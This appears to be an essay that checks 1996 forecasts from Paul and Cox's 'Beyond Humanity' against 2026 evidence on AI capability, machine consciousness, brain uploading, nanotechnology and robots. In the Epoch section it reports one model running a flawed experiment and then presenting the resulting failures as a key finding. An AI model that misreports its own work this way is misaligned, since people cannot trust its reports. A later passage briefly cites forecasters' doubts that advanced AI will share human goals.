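| Human minds mingle in computer networks | Still open | Experimenters have sent only very simple signals between brains |
| Robots evolve and change society | Too vague | Robots have changed factories, but the wording sets no threshold |
| Religion faces a new future | Too vague | The wording gives a topic and no outcome |

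### When does the main forecast expire?

According to the press release that Enigl forwarded, machines would probably replace human intelligence within the lifespan of many people alive in 1996. The National Center for Health Statistics put US life expectancy at birth that year at 76.1 years, so an American born in 1996 who lives that long will die around 2072.

More than half of a generation outlives its average lifespan, because deaths in childhood and early adulthood pull the average down. About 3.9 million babies were born in the United States in 1996, and roughly two million of them should still be alive in 2072. The table also applies the death rates of a single year to a whole lifetime, so its figure will be too low if medicine improves.

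The forecast runs to at least the 2070s, and only 30 of its roughly 76 years have passed. None of the lines quoted from the book gives a calendar year, so there is no earlier deadline to check.

### Have machines overtaken human intelligence?

The best evidence for Paul and Cox comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He produced it with Claude, an AI system from Anthropic, according to the German news report *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (KIberblick, 2026). The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

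Nobody can read that much code, so the people who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, relied on four checks. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes them:

- Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, so Alpöge could not have proved an easier statement under the same name.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and got the same raw proof file.
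- Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's statement and found that they matched exactly.
- Several checking programs, written in different programming languages, accepted the raw proof. Two of them come with a mathematical proof of their own that they cannot accept a false one.

The proof is correct, but KIberblick reported on 22 November that nobody had yet understood it. In this one case, people could confirm a machine's reasoning before they could follow it, which is close to what Paul and Cox had in mind. But a human mathematician still worked with the machine, on a problem that another human had posed.

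AI does less well at ordinary research work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models on tasks that staff do at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. None did any task to the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported an earlier round in October. The two best models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the items on a checklist for human work. Some items may be much easier than others, so this score does not mean that the work was 65% finished. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and set the limit on their output so low that 22% of the runs gave no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models, so the report would have to be redone.

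Epoch's results also make AI look somewhat worse than it is. Before the October round, Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first attempt. If testers drop each task once a machine masters it, only tasks that machines fail will remain. How quickly testers have to drop tasks is a better measure of progress. In an earlier trial by Anson Ho, a senior researcher at Epoch, AI failed every task, but Ho expected that to change by the end of the decade.

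Both kinds of evidence fit the description in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026). The term artificial general intelligence (AGI) is disputed, but Mollick uses it to mean an AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. By that standard, he calls Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, with important gaps. His definition leaves out physical work, dealing with people and most actual jobs, since using a computer is only one part of them. Paul and Cox's forecast covers all of these, so a machine that fully met Mollick's definition would still not fulfill the forecast.

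### Is any machine conscious?

Paul and Cox forecast conscious machines as well as capable ones. In 2015, Paul wrote that the technologies needed to make them were "not on hand".

Today's language models are trained on human writing, which is full of descriptions of inner life, so the question has become harder to answer by talking to them. Researchers have therefore started to study how the models work instead of the text they produce.

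In 2023, 19 researchers led by Patrick Butlin and Robert Long listed 14 properties that scientific theories associate with consciousness. One such theory holds that a mind is conscious when information enters a limited central workspace that broadcasts it to the rest of the system. An engineer can check whether a machine has anything like this workspace. The researchers concluded that no AI system of the time was conscious, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one with the listed properties.

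In January 2026, the think tank Rethink Priorities published a model that combines evidence from many competing views of consciousness. The researchers found that the evidence was against 2024's language models being conscious, though not decisively, and that the case against simpler programs was much stronger.

Both assessments cover systems that are now old, and the first uses functionalism as a working assumption. If consciousness needs living tissue, a machine could have all 14 properties and feel nothing. This half of the forecast is still unresolved, and it could stay that way even after machines surpass people at every task.

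### How soon could the rest follow?

Some forecasters expect machines to overtake people very soon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather keep it and dismiss all its human researchers than employ the world's best human team without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

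Their main evidence is an estimate from METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities. METR thinks Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a factor of 1.7, which is about what one gets by counting 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale. They then extend several trends:

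| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| The group's main model, adjusted to fit the 1.7 figure | February 2027 |
| Growth in AI's judgement about research | July or September 2027 |
| Share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Staff reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |

The dates agree closely, but they are not independent, because most rely on the METR estimate or on figures from Anthropic. METR's range for the speed-up runs from 1.3 to 3. The forecast is also very new. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up this large by November 2026 at under 4%. Lifland and colleagues were right to change their minds on new evidence, but a model whose August forecast needed such a large revision could be wrong again.

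Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect AI to improve quickly, but they think people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. They give the example of medicine, where AI may find new drugs much faster, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. Patients will therefore not benefit at the same speed unless somebody also reforms drug testing.

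Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between tasks with answers that are easy to check and open-ended ones. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. This matters for the 2027 forecast because AI can't replace researchers who do open-ended work unless it can do that work too. But a failure in 2026 is only weak evidence about 2028, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test with better models.

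The two sides disagree more about the next few years than about Paul and Cox's forecast. Slow organisations might delay the effects of AI by ten or twenty years, but the forecast would still have a generation left to come true. It would fail if machines never learned to do open-ended work well, or if people kept them under control indefinitely. Kapoor and colleagues hope for something like the second outcome, in which reformed institutions guide how society uses the technology.

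### An unusual century and an unexpected route

The claim that the 21st century will be "nothing like" the 20th is too vague to judge, since every century differs from the one before. Paul and Cox added that the century would resemble no earlier forecast, but Moravec had published one very similar to theirs in 1988, so this claim will be false if their own forecast comes true.

Paul and Cox also made the more specific prediction that computing, neuroscience and nanotechnology would combine. Computing advanced as rapidly as they expected, but today's AI came from large neural networks trained on data, with little help from the other two fields.

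An artificial neural network is a very large set of adjustable numbers, arranged in layers that pass signals forward. The idea dates from the 1940s and is loosely based on nerve cells, but it does not involve copying a real brain. To train a language model, engineers give it a passage of text, have it predict the next word and adjust the numbers slightly so that the right word becomes more likely. They repeat this an enormous number of times. Later they give the model problems and reward it for good answers.

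Moravec had pointed to this route with his example of programs that learned unusual typefaces. Training also helps explain the wide gap that Kapoor and colleagues describe. It works best when a computer can check whether an answer is right, as Lean can with a proof, but no program can check whether a research question is good.

Molecular nanotechnology has made much less progress. Researchers at IBM had already spelled out the company's name with 35 individual atoms in 1989, before Paul and Cox wrote, but nobody has since built the general-purpose machine that Drexler proposed, which would build products to order, molecule by molecule. The nearest thing to success is protein design. Drexler suggested in 1981 that engineers could start by designing proteins, the molecules that carry out most functions in living cells. David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing them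 by computer, and AI now helps with that work. Writers in the 1990s had hoped that nanotechnology would supply the computers for AI, but AI may instead help to produce molecular machines, if they do arrive.

The prediction is partly met, because one of the three fields has developed as Paul and Cox expected and the other two still have 74 years of the century left. But the order of events weakens their larger argument, because capable machines have arrived while uploading remains far off.

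### Could anyone upload a mind yet?

Nobody has uploaded a person, and the largest brain maps are still tiny compared with a human brain. In October 2024, the FlyWire consortium published a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. In April 2025, the MICrONS project published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with about 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses.

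A human brain has a volume of roughly 1.3 million cubic millimetres, so the volume mapped by MICrONS would have to double about twenty times to match it. At one doubling every two years, that would take until about 2065, just inside the deadline. But brain mapping has no established growth trend like Moore's law, so the date is only an illustration.

Researchers map dead brain tissue by cutting it into extremely thin slices, photographing them with an electron microscope and using software to trace each cell from slice to slice. A person uploaded this way would leave no living original behind. They would avoid the awkwardness of meeting their own copy, but they would have to die first and trust that the copy worked.

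Emulating a brain takes more than a map of its wiring. Biologists published the wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, in 1986. Nearly forty years later, nobody had a simulation that reproduced everything the worm does. The wiring shows which cells connect, but not how strongly each one affects the next or how those effects change as the animal learns. There has been some progress with flies. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues built a simple computer model from the FlyWire map and correctly predicted which neurons respond to the taste of sugar. The model is still far from a copy of one particular fly and what it had learned.

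The prediction that people will escape death by copying their minds has no date, so it remains open. There has been less progress toward it than toward most of the other testable predictions.

### Are machines crowding people out?

Machines have clearly begun to take over people's work, though they can do that without taking people's place on Earth. Epoch now partly automates the chart-making its staff used to do, and Paul remarked in 2015 that corporations were already trying to minimise the labour they needed from "pesky people".

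There is no sign yet that machines are replacing humanity. The world had about 5.8 billion people in 1996 and has more than 8 billion now. Machines use a growing amount of electricity, but people still own the power stations and decide where to build the data centres.

A population can still shrink after machines take over its work. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960, because tractors and lorries did their work and farmers stopped breeding them. People are in a much better position because they own property, make laws and decide for themselves whether to have children, but their safety depends on keeping those powers. Lifland and colleagues doubt that people will keep them, because they think AI companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher share human goals. They want an industry-wide pause followed by an international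 agreement. Paul thought such efforts futile, and wrote in 2015 that humanity as a whole "is not really in charge of the situation".

The prediction that humanity will outlast its bodies is still open because no one can test it without a working upload of a human mind. Even with one, people would disagree about whether the upload was human.

### Linked minds, robots and religion

The publisher also promised the "direct co-mingling of human consciousness" in computers. BrainNet, an experiment that researchers at the University of Washington described in 2019, comes closer to this than the internet, whose users still communicate through words, pictures and sounds. Groups of three played a simple game in which they had to decide whether to rotate a falling block. Two players in each group could see where the block had to go, and sensors on their scalps picked up their answers. The third player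 received each answer through a magnetic pulse, which made them see a flash of light for "rotate" and no flash for "don't". The groups decided correctly about 81% of the time. Their brains did communicate, but each message carried only a yes or no, which falls far short of co-mingling consciousness.

Robots have become widespread but not general-purpose. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots at work in the world's factories in 2024, and most of them repeat a narrow set of movements. Driverless cars operate in far less predictable settings. Kapoor and colleagues describe them as safer than human drivers but say people still resist them, so how quickly robots spread depends on more than their ability. According to a 1995 interview in a collection of predictions at Elon University, Moravec expected robots to do every job at least as well as people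 by around 2040, about fourteen years from now. The publicity for *Beyond Humanity* described robots so generally that almost any future with robots would fit it.

The publisher's claim about religion is even vaguer. It would be equally true if church attendance fell or rose by 2100, or if people started to worship machines.
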